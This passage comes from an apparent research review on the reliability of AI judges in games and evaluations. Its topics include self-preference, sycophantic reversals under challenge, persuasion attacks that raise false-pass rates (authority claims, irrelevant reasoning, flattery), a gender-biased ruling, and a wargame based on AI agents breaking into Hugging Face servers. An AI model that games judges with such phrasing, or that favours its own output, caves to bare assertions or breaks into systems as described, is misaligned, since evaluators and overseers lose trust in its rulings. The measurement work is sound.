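GPT-4o met this standard on three of the four criteria for judging summaries, with scores of 0.05 and 0.06, but scored 0.29 on the fourth, coherence. Scores for the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.04 on relevance to 0.92 on factual consistency. None of the seven judges met the standard on every criterion.

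More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o judged how natural a conversation sounded, its figure improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But asking for reasoning made GPT-4o-mini's figure worse on all five criteria, for example from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness, although Choi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings a further improvement.

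This measure can also miss a steady shift. If a synonym made the judge add one point to every score, the same texts would still be grouped together, and the variance within each group would not change. A designer can detect such a shift by also comparing the average odds under each wording. Longer instructions can cause one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges were usually more lenient about a rule when it was part of a long list.

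### A judge's own writing

If models both play and referee a game, the referee may favour plans written by its own model. Counting how often a judge picks its own work doesn't settle this, because the work may really be better. Ansari and colleagues instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

Self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

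The eight judges weren't told who had written each answer, but all of them favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges placed them at about 4.7, a difference of 2.9 places. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, 0.32 places, and the other judges ranked its answers last.

The measure of self-preference has a ceiling that makes some judges look fairer than they are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. But the other judges placed those answers at about 2.0, so even if Opus had always ranked them first, the difference could hardly have exceeded one place.

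GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of five, than other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. This could happen if it scores all answers strictly but its own less strictly, which a comparison of raw scores alone would not show.

Showing the judges the authors' names reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places, so recognising a name can't be the main cause. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. A reader commenting on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early account of the problem, also suggested that a judge has to work out its own answer to a question to check someone else's, and that two copies of a model tend to reach the same answer. A model refereeing a matrix game might find a plan plausible because it would have made the same assumptions.

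Other studies found that judges had a much weaker preference for their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges favoured their own family slightly, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and the third marked its own family down by 2.8. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern among leading models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers to allow for real differences in quality, and found no effect for any of three model families.

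The difference may come from the tasks, the models, or the use of scores instead of ranks. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so we don't yet know whose rankings were more accurate. More capable models don't seem to be the solution, since Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

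Training can also give copies of the same model different characters. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that a judge's character changed how severely it scored identical stories. The judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly.

The most direct way to test whether an author's name influences a model's judgment is to change only the name. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* does this by giving a reviewing model the same computer code under different authors' names. The model decides whether to accept the code or test it first. A game designer could do the same with the name of a player, a country or a character.

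### Persuasive phrasing in a role-playing game

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* tests whether the way a player describes an action changes the judge's ruling. The judges decide only whether the action needs a dice roll. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 5,376 player statements, and people experienced with the game checked them. Of these, 4,608 describe actions risky enough to need a roll, and the other 768 describe routine actions that should succeed without one. The actions involve 16 skills, such as climbing and first aid. The researchers left out social skills such as persuasion because human referees often disagree about them.

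Each action appears in four versions:

- **Neutral:** the player states the action plainly.
- **Authority:** the player claims expertise or shows great confidence.
- **Irrelevant reasoning:** the player gives a plausible-sounding cause that doesn't affect whether the rule applies.
- **Omission:** the player leaves out or plays down the risks.

A false pass is a ruling that lets a risky action succeed without a roll. The table gives the average false-pass rates across all 22 judges and the individual rates for four of them.

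| Phrasing | Average of 22 judges | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.63% | 8.33% | 2.69% | 0.87% | 0.69% |
| Authority | 9.58% | 19.01% | 5.21% | 0.87% | 5.64% |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 17.05% | 43.14% | 19.53% | 9.42% | 3.04% |
| Omission | 6.78% | 14.32% | 6.08% | 3.30% | 2.00% |
| All phrasings | 9.26% | 21.20% | 8.38% | 3.61% | 2.84% |

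When rhetoric changed a ruling, it almost always made the judge more lenient. Irrelevant reasoning was the most damaging phrasing for 17 of the 22 judges, and it raised GPT-5.4's false passes from 96 to 497 out of 1,152. The judges demanded an unnecessary roll for only 0.08 per cent of the routine actions.

False-pass rates did not fall steadily with newer models. OpenAI's rate rose from 16.7 per cent for GPT-5 to 21.2 for GPT-5.4, then fell to 8.4 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's rose from 4.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.6 for Sonnet 4.6, then fell to 3.6 for Sonnet 5. The two models built to reason at length did no better than the others. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a rate of 12.7 per cent, against 10.0 for the ordinary version, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of the highest rates.

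The exact rates depend on which model wrote the material. Judges failed on 17 per cent of Gemini's material but 2 per cent of GPT-5.4's. This is partly because Gemini wrote harder situations. Even its neutral statements produced a false-pass rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4's. The comparison between phrasings is more reliable because each situation appears in all four phrasings. Judges were not clearly more or less vulnerable to statements from their own model family.

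*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, using an automated fantasy game in which a language model judges whether each action is allowed. The experiment tested 11 kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery and false claims about the rules, on four small or older models. The judges usually rejected these attempts, but Llama 3.3 accepted them much more often than Gemma 2. Six of the nine people who tried the game still thought the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around.

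The same judge let a male character explore alone but refused to let a female character do so because she was a girl. Nobody had tried to persuade it either way. Phrasing tests like those in the *Call of Cthulhu* benchmark would miss this kind of bias unless they also varied who performs the action.

### When a player objects

A player who dislikes a ruling may argue with the judge. *Challenging the Evaluator* tested how eight models from 2024 and 2025 responded to objections, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model answered a question and then received a different answer from another model. About half of the original answers were wrong, and in those cases the other model's answer was always correct.

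The researchers either presented the challenge as a user's reply or showed the model both answers together in a new conversation. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the model saw the other answer | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers together | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
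| User's reply with an answer only, formally worded | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| User's reply that simply asserts an answer | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

Models were best at telling good challenges from bad ones when they saw both answers together. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, dropped 80 per cent of its correct answers when a user replied with full reasoning, but 43 per cent when it compared the two answers afresh. GPT-4o-mini, however, dropped more correct answers in the direct comparison.

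The last two rows contain no reasoning, yet the rate at which models dropped correct answers rose from 16 to 76 per cent. The formal version also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a model that gives up three-quarters of its correct answers in response to a bare assertion is a poor judge of confidently stated arguments.

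Every kind of challenge improved accuracy in this experiment, but only because so many of the original answers were wrong. If a judge were right on 80 per cent of its rulings, players challenged all of them, and the judge changed right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, accuracy would fall to 57 per cent when players replied with full reasoning and to 66 per cent when the judge compared both sides afresh. These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because the experiment used questions on which models disagreed. They still suggest that a game should limit appeals and send each one to a fresh judge that sees the ruling and the objection side by side.

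A judge can see evidence on both sides of a claim and still give a one-sided verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. They sometimes chose one side even though they could say that the evidence was mixed. In most of these cases the judge had listed evidence for the other side, but two open-weight judges had done so in only 47 and 35 per cent of theirs.

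### Which influences are errors

The order of two arguments and the use of bullet points are not evidence about whether an army will reach Madrid, so a judge that changes its odds because of either has made an error. Length is less clear-cut, because a longer argument may contain more good reasons, so a test should separate padding from added substance, as Soumik's did.

Claims of expertise can be evidence. Suppose the march has a 70 per cent chance of success if the commander knows the route and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. A referee who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the chance of success at 55 per cent, and should raise it to 70 if the briefing then confirms that the commander knows the route.

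A player's unsupported claim should count for less. Suppose every player whose commander knows the route would say so, but 60 per cent of the others would too. Out of 200 players, half of whom have a commander who knows the route, 160 would make the claim and 100 of those would be telling the truth. The chance of success is then (0.625 × 70) + (0.375 × 40), or about 59 per cent. If every player would make the claim, hearing it should not change the odds.

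The *Call of Cthulhu* results therefore don't carry over directly to matrix games. One of the benchmark's examples of irrelevant reasoning is that a wall has rough bricks. Rough bricks don't remove the need for a dice roll, but they do make the wall easier to climb, so a matrix-game referee could reasonably raise the odds. The referee shouldn't treat the climb as certain, though, or accept that the bricks are rough when the briefing describes smooth marble.

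An objection, likewise, should change the odds only if it adds something, such as an established fact that the judge overlooked.

An experimenter could test whether a judge treats a player's credential as evidence by giving the judge the same argument with three briefings, one that confirms the credential, one that contradicts it and one that doesn't mention it. A good judge would raise the odds most when the briefing confirms the credential and give no credit when the briefing contradicts it. A judge that raised the odds equally in all three cases would be responding to the wording alone. The *Call of Cthulhu* benchmark can't show which of these a judge is doing, because it varies the player's phrasing but keeps the facts of each situation fixed.

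## Fixed rules, limited adjustment and free judgement compared

A game designer can also change how much a judge decides. In October 2026, Epstein compared rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication, and a panel of judges, using the same actions and dice.

### The same actions and rolls, ruled on again

The actions come from a Long Game Project exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven characters, including the lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents, act over six turns, each representing a month. The games differ in what the characters accept as proof of the agents' intentions: the agents' written reasoning, their behaviour alone, or written reasoning that a second source confirms. Epstein used nine games, with three sets of dice rolls for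 each standard of proof. Each game has 42 actions, for a total of 378.

A fixed script supplied every action, so no player reacted to a ruling. Epstein kept each action, its reasons and objections, and its roll of a 20-sided die, and replaced only the ruling. There were four kinds of adjudicator:

- **Rulebook (rigid):** the Long Game Project's published rule sets the odds from the player's claim and the number of reasons and objections.
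- **Limited adjustment (semi-rigid):** a model starts from the rulebook's figures and may change them within bounds, explaining why.
- **Free judgement:** a model sets the difficulty and modifier itself and treats the player's stated odds as one more claim.
- **Panel:** four models from different developers (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) rule separately under the free-judgement prompt, and the median of their implied probabilities decides.

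The comparison replays single rulings under each adjudicator rather than whole games. If whole games were replayed, a changed ruling in turn two would put the players in a different situation and lead them to choose different actions, so nobody could tell which later differences came from the adjudicator. Replaying single rulings doesn't show how one changed ruling affects the rest of a game. The judges' inputs still differed in one way, because each judge also saw its own earlier rulings in that game.

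### How often a judge disagreed with itself

Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule on all the actions again under limited adjustment and free judgement. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed (the judge's noise floor), with 95 per cent intervals.

| Judge | Limited adjustment | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |

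Opus changed the outcomes of about 11 of 378 actions under limited adjustment and 60 under free judgement. It changed more outcomes under free judgement in all nine games. Gemini did so in six games and changed the same number under both methods in the other three. The judge received the same information about each action under both methods, so the difference comes from who sets the starting figure.

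Two rulings give different outcomes only if the roll falls between their odds, so the share of changed outcomes should roughly equal the average gap between the odds. Judging by these results, the odds in two free rulings by Opus on the same action probably differed by about 16 percentage points on average. Epstein's other figures also show a rough match between the gap and the share of changed outcomes. Replacing Opus with Gemini under free judgement moved the odds by 20.4 points on average and changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes.

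That 17.5 per cent includes the noise of both judges. Suppose that, for a given action and roll, one judge passes the action with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. They disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The average of their noise floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average floor from the disagreement leaves

(*p* − *q*)²

which is zero if the judges have the same tendencies. So Epstein compares each change of model with the average of the two floors.

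| Method | Outcomes changed by replacing Opus with Gemini | Average noise floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited adjustment | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 points |
| Free judgement | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 points |

A difference of 3 points could mean that the models disagree strongly about three actions in a hundred, or slightly about many more. It could also be chance. When Epstein recalculated the intervals by leaving out one game at a time, both included zero.

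The subtraction behind these estimates also depends on Opus being about equally noisy in direct requests and in agent sessions, which add their own instructions and tools. Epstein used agent sessions for the repeat runs but direct requests for the comparison with Gemini. Switching between the two changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes under limited adjustment and 14.6 per cent under free judgement, neither clearly more than Opus's own noise.

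Epstein advises designers to choose the method before the model. The results support this if the aim is consistency, because rerunning the same free judge changed almost as many outcomes as using another developer's model.

### Two judges with the same permission

Under limited adjustment, both models received the same instruction to start from the rulebook and depart from it where the argument justified doing so. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty on 92.9 per cent of rulings, and Opus on 16.4 per cent.

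Gemini's noise floor was twice as high as Opus's, even though Gemini usually left the difficulty alone. A judge can keep the rulebook's difficulty and still vary the modifier. A judge that often changes the difficulty can be consistent if it makes much the same change every time. Opus's average difficulty was close to the rulebook's (9.1 or 9.4, depending on how Epstein ran it, against 9.3), so its increases and decreases largely balanced out.

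An instruction to adjust "where justified" doesn't specify how much the judge will adjust. A designer who changes models but keeps the same prompt could go from a judge that rarely adjusts the difficulty to one that nearly always does. Logging how often and how far the judge departs from the rulebook would reveal such a change.

Epstein also found that the action explained 34 per cent of the variation in the judges' odds. The method explained 0.2 per cent, the model 1.0 per cent, and the combination of method and model 5.6 per cent. The combination matters more than either alone because changing the method affected the two models' odds in opposite directions. With direct requests, going from limited adjustment to free judgement raised Opus's average odds from 71 to 77 per cent and lowered Gemini's from 75 to 67. Averaging over both models would make the method seem to have hardly any effect.

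None of these factors explains the remaining 59 per cent of the variation. Part of it is the judges' own noise, and the rest is disagreement about particular actions, with no general pattern.

### Forty changed outcomes, eight more passes

Of the 378 actions, 271 passed under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. But the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. The table gives the same breakdown for every adjudicator, derived from Epstein's totals.

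| Adjudicator | Passes | Failures turned into passes | Passes turned into failures | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | – | – |
| Limited adjustment, Gemini | 279 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Limited adjustment, Opus (direct request) | 265 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Limited adjustment, Opus (agent session) | 258 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Free judgement, Gemini | 251 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Free judgement, Opus (direct request) | 287 | 27 | 11 | 38 |
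| Free judgement, Opus (agent session) | 280 | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Panel | 279 | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Gemini under limited adjustment and the panel both passed 279 actions (73.8 per cent, against the rulebook's 71.7), although the panel changed more than twice as many of the rulebook's outcomes. An audit of pass rates alone would miss this difference. It would also miss the 16 actions that went from pass to fail, which would matter to the players affected.

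Changes in rulings don't always cancel out this closely. When Opus made limited adjustments in the agent session, 16 of its 19 changes went against the player. On direct requests, the two free judges' pass totals differed by 36, or nearly 10 per cent of the actions. Epstein writes that changing the adjudicator leaves the total about where it was, but that understates the difference between these two judges. Readers can identify an unusually harsh or lenient judge from its pass rate, but they can't tell how many rulings changed.

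Some of the changes in the table are noise rather than considered departures from the rulebook. The rulebook always produces the same ruling, so its noise floor is zero, and the average of its floor and the judge's is half the judge's. In the runs Epstein repeated, the free judges changed roughly 12 per cent of outcomes, and a little over half of that falls within the average floor. The other 4 to 5 percentage points are the better estimate of real disagreement with the rulebook.

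Yorke found the same pattern in comparisons of chatbot answers. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the overall score by only 0.18 points out of 100 but changed 38.3 per cent of the individual outcomes, 19 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. The overall score was good enough to compare two models but less reliable for ranking one among many, since the same model placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in three identical runs.

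### Spread and confidence as warning signs

Epstein expected the panel's spread, the gap between its most and least generous members, to indicate which rulings were fragile without the need to run everything twice. A wide spread would mark a hard case, and rulings on hard cases would change more often.

The results don't support that prediction. The panel changed the rulebook's outcome on 9.1 per cent of actions with a spread under 15 points, 10.9 per cent with a spread of 15 to 35 points, and 10.5 per cent with a spread over 35 points. The correlation between the spread and a changed outcome was 0.02.

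However, these are departures from the rulebook, which don't show that the panel's rulings are unstable. Suppose a player makes an inflated claim and the rulebook gives the action a 90 per cent chance, while all four panel members put it near 50. The spread among the members is narrow, but the panel and the rulebook give different outcomes if the roll falls between the two figures. Epstein never ran the panel a second time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wide spread predicts that the panel would give a different ruling on the same claim.

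Epstein tested how much the panel depended on any one member by removing each in turn and taking the median of the other three. This moved the odds by 4.2 points on average and changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes. All four members had a similar influence on the difficulty. Replacing a lone free judge moved the odds by 20.4 points, but removing one judge out of four is a much smaller change than replacing the only one. A fairer comparison would replace one panel member with a fifth model.

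The judges' stated confidence did not help either, because none of the panel's 1,511 individual rulings counted as "not sure". Yet outcomes changed 13 to 16 per cent of the time on a second run with the same prompt and two of the same models. Epstein borrowed the "not sure" option from some of the voting methods that Mouat describes, in which the number of players who choose it shows how divisive a question is.

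The set-up may partly explain this result. Panel members received exactly the same prompt as a judge ruling alone, and Epstein counted "not sure" only for the panel, so the prompt may have done little to invite that answer. Epstein concludes that judges won't abstain unless the prompt forces them to consider it, and leaves open whether a forced "not sure" would be informative.

No judge refused to rule in any of 3,421 calls. In an earlier pilot, one judge twice declined to rule on an action that touched on biological risk, then complied.

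### How many rulings a conclusion rests on

Analysts run exercises like this one to draw conclusions, so a changed ruling matters most when it changes a conclusion. Of the published exercise's four findings, two depend on a resource, which many actions affect, crossing a threshold, and two depend on one named action succeeding.

Epstein recalculated the findings from each adjudicator's rulings, keeping the players' actions as they were. As a check, the software first had to reproduce from the logs every resource level and finding in the original games. The table shows in how many of the nine games each finding occurred. Its last two columns show how often that number changed when one of six AI adjudicators replaced the rulebook, and when one of four judges ruled a second time.

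| Finding | Rulings behind it | Rulebook | AI adjudicators, first runs | Changed by new adjudicator | Changed by second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 games | 9 games | 0 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Outside investigators get access to the incident's third phase | 76 | 3 games | 2 or 3 games | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| The next agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 games | 6 to 9 games | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
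| Investigators admit that reasoning traces may not show why an AI acted | 11 | 8 games | 7 or 8 games | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

The finding about the next generation of agents was the least secure, because the direction of change differed between runs. On the first runs every change was upward, which suggested that the AI judges were consistently more favourable to it than the rulebook. On the second runs its rating rose for one judge and fell for the other three. An analyst who had run each judge only once would have mistaken noise for a pattern.

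Epstein concludes that analysts should count the rulings behind a conclusion before they argue about the quality of the judge. This is sensible and easy to do, because the count comes directly from the game's logs. But among the four findings, those with fewer rulings didn't always change more often. The finding with 11 rulings changed less often than the one with 15, and no more often than the one with 76.

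Whether a result holds under a different judge depends on its margin as well as the number of rulings behind it. An action that succeeds with a roll of 18 when it needs 5 will still succeed under most other judges, even though it is a single ruling. A resource that just reaches its threshold can fall short if one outcome changes, even when 190 rulings contribute to it. Epstein acknowledges the problem of near-threshold results and offers the rule as a hypothesis.

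A model ranking can be based on many votes and still have a small margin between the leading models. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated which votes most influenced the order of the leading models, removed them and recalculated the ranking. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

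That is a worst case, since removing the same number of votes at random would rarely matter. But it suggests adding to Epstein's count the smallest number of rulings that would have to change to overturn the conclusion. If a judge changes 5 per cent of 190 rulings, or about 10, a finding that takes 30 particular changes to overturn is secure, but one that takes a single change is not.

Even comparing the number of games can miss changes in individual results. In Gemini's second run under free judgement, the totals for the four findings changed by a combined three games, but five of the 36 individual results changed, so some changes must have cancelled out.

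### An anchor that the player chooses

Limited adjustment produced the most consistent judges. This was predictable because, as Epstein points out, a judge that starts from a given number should vary less than one that doesn't. The experiment adds a measurement of how large the effect is.

In this exercise, the starting number also depends on the player's claim. If the player claimed 80 per cent instead of 60 for the march to Madrid, the rulebook's odds would rise from 70 to 90. A judge that stays close to the rulebook will consistently give the player those extra 20 points.

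Epstein measured how closely each adjudicator followed the players' claims by correlating the claimed odds with the difficulty. A correlation of −1 means the difficulty follows the claim exactly, and 0 means no relation.

| Adjudicator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | −1.00 |
| Limited adjustment, Gemini | −0.93 |
| Limited adjustment, Opus | −0.60 and −0.65 |
| Free judgement, Gemini | −0.31 |
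| Free judgement, Opus | −0.14 and −0.41 |
| Panel | +0.09 |

Most of these figures leave out the modifier, so a correlation with the implied probability would have been more informative. The panel's rulings have no modifier, so its figure describes the whole ruling, and it shows that the panel's odds were almost unrelated to what the players claimed.

If the players' claims reflect real knowledge of their plans, the panel ignored useful evidence. If the claims are mostly noise, the panel was right to ignore them, and the rulebook builds that noise into every ruling, so a judge that follows the rulebook closely is consistently wrong. Only actions with known outcomes could show which is the case.

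Claims by players that are themselves language models may be unreliable. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of completing programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The models remained overconfident even in a test where they saw the results of their earlier attempts. In 61.7 per cent of the debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran, both sides put their chance of winning at 75 per cent or more. People overclaim too, and Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 per cent on average.

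Unlike Epstein's scripted players, live players could learn from the rulings. Once they noticed that higher claims brought higher odds, they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the most consistent judges would reward exaggeration most reliably.

Other experiments show that an irrelevant number can make a model's scores more consistent. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by 0.03 points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.71 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

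In one case, the irrelevant note changed GPT-4.1's score for a piece of creative writing and also made the model more consistent. Without the note, the model gave a probability of 0.93 to a score starting with "5" and 0.07 to one starting with "4". With the note, the probability of "4" was practically 1. Two sampled runs would have disagreed on the first digit about 14 per cent of the time without the note and almost never with it.

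Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. Showing the model a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent, and 17 of its 167 correct answers changed to the wrong label it was shown. A warning to ignore the earlier label prevented the drop in accuracy. In a separate test, a similar warning did not reduce the overall shift in numerical scores.

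These effects may differ in size for Epstein's judges, because they were instructed to start from a rulebook figure rather than a random one. But the results show that an anchor with no value as evidence can produce low noise.

A designer could keep the benefit of an anchor by taking it from something the player doesn't control. Epstein notes that the Naval War College's version of rigid adjudication uses tables of data that don't depend on the player's claim. A matrix game could similarly give each type of action a standard starting chance and let the judge adjust it for the arguments. Designers could also easily test whether overclaiming sways the judges by raising every claim by 20 points, leaving the arguments unchanged and having the judges rule again. If the judges are assessing plausibility, their odds should barely change.

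### The limits of the experiment

Nobody knows which of Epstein's rulings were right, because the events are fictional and no human referees ruled on the same actions. Every AI adjudicator gave average odds between 67 and 77 per cent, well above the players' claims. This could mean the judges were lenient or the players were too cautious.

A model can score consistently across repeated runs and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 short answers three times each. They gave identical scores all three times on 97 and 92 per cent of the answers, but their correlations with people's scores were only 0.28 and 0.34.

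Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings. That would help, but people can also disagree for good reasons. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

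On ten answers where the marking rules were clear, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the models did, so they were not simply less careful. Their disagreement came from the five answers to one question, where the rules didn't cover a correct conclusion that left out the decisive law. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of ten and the third gave 1 or 2. Most of the models came close to the majority, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Two wargamers might disagree in the same way over an action that the game's briefing doesn't cover, and agreeing with one of them would not make a judge right.

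The evidence on consistency is narrow too, coming from one scenario, nine games and two repeated judges. The same action texts recur with different dice, so the 378 rulings cover fewer than 378 different arguments. The table of findings is exploratory, because Epstein didn't decide beforehand which comparisons mattered most and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

Epstein used the providers' default temperatures without recording them and didn't fix the model versions, so an exact repeat may be impossible. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and an unannounced model update in between could have added to the noise floors. An update is unlikely to explain the Opus result, however. Each Opus repeat was accidentally started twice, which produced three runs, and every pair of them, including the two from the same day, differed on at least 14.3 per cent of outcomes under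 free judgement.

Epstein, who founded the company that runs the exercise, could also benefit if more people adopt these methods. The rulings and analysis scripts are available on request, but the exercise software isn't public. The main results are still plausible because they include a failed prediction and a noise test that weakened some earlier conclusions, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with another scenario.

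### A statement to publish with the rulings

Epstein proposes that anyone publishing results from a model judge should include an "adjudication statement" with eight items. The table also shows how Epstein filled it in for this experiment.

| Item | What to report | Epstein's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How far the judge may depart from the rules, and whether it may abstain | The four methods, with "not sure" counted only for the panel |
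| Judge | The exact model version, settings and surrounding software | Models and software named, but version identifiers and temperature not recorded |
| Scoring guide | Its full text and the order of the items | One prompt per method, available on request |
| Agreement between judges | Agreement within a panel, or the share of rulings that another developer's model changes | Results for changes of model and for the panel's spread |
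| The judge's share | How much of the variation or the final score depends on the judge | The breakdown of variation in the odds |
| Human audit | How many rulings people checked, who checked them and how often they disagreed | None, but planned |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | A count for every main finding | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
| Noise floor | The share of rulings the judge changes on a second run | 2.9 to 6.1 per cent with limited adjustment, 13.5 to 15.9 with free judgement |

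The judge's share of the score is easiest to state if software checks everything it can, such as whether a player had the resources for an action, and the judge scores only the rest. If the judge controls 15 per cent of the total score, replacing the judge can change that total by at most 15 per cent of the scale, though this could still change who wins a close game.

If players give their own odds in a game, the statement should also include whether those odds affect the ruling. Otherwise, readers could mistake a low noise floor for careful judgement when the judge is mostly repeating the players' odds.

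Epstein is too optimistic in writing that evaluators can fill in every item except the noise floor from existing records. The human audit, the only one of the eight items that bears directly on whether the rulings are right, needs people to rule on a sample of the actions.

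## Scoring guides and breaking a judgement into parts

A designer can specify what the judge should consider and still let it decide the score, usually by writing a rubric. This scoring guide lists criteria, describes what each score looks like, gives examples and explains how the separate scores combine. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one model with two rubrics as two different judges, because they can give the same argument different scores.

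### A rubric for plausibility

A short rubric for a matrix game might have four criteria, each worth up to four points. Odd scores are for cases in between.

| Criterion | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with known facts | The briefing contradicts a key premise | The briefing is silent on the key premises | The briefing confirms the key premises |
| Means available | The player lacks something essential | The player is short of something useful | The player has everything the action needs |
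| Causal link | The result would not follow even if the action went to plan | One further thing must happen | The result follows directly |
| Objections | An unanswered objection would defeat the action | An unanswered objection would make the action harder | No serious objection remains |

Suppose two players in the Peninsular War game want to take Madrid. The first wants to move an army there by forced march. According to the briefing, the road is good and the commander knows it (4 points), but the army has lost most of its supply wagons (1). A march is a direct way to get there (4), although enemy cavalry could slow the column (2).

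The second player wants to scare the garrison out of the city with a rumour that a large army is coming. The briefing confirms most of what the player says about the garrison's low morale (3), and the player has agents in the city to spread the story (4). But the garrison would have to believe the rumour and then decide to leave (1), and it could send scouts to check (2).

| Argument | Facts | Means | Causal link | Objections | Average, equal weights | Average, means counted double |
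|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced march | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.4 |
| Rumour | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

With equal weights the march is more plausible, and with a double weight on means the rumour is. The judge hasn't changed its mind about anything. The march leads by one point on facts and three on the causal link, and trails by three on means, so it comes out ahead whenever

facts weight + (3 × causal link weight) > 3 × means weight

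The weights therefore decide some of the close cases, even if the designer picked them without thinking. One way to choose them is to have experienced players score arguments on the four criteria and say which argument in each pair is more plausible. The designer can then look for weights that reproduce the players' choices. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) has data of this kind for legal work, with 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices by the same practising lawyers on 30 tasks.

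Any weighted average also lets high scores make up for a fatal flaw. A plan to cross the sea without ships could get zero for means, full marks for everything else if nobody objects, and an average of 3 out of 4. The rubric could cap the total at 1 when any criterion scores zero. A harsher rule would use the lowest score as the total, but then the march and the rumour tie at 1. Multiplying the scores puts the march ahead, by 32 to 24. None of these totals is a probability of success, so the referee still has to convert them into odds.

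### Vague criteria, halos and gaps

Criteria such as "realistic" or "well supported" still leave most of the judgement to the judge. Roy and colleagues give the example of a rubric for whether a reply is "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge may give a high score to a fluent reply with a made-up 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* measured how much such wording leaves open to interpretation. Five models applied 56 rules, adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the scenarios. Telling a model to interpret the rules by a different method, such as one that lawyers use, could also reverse its verdict.

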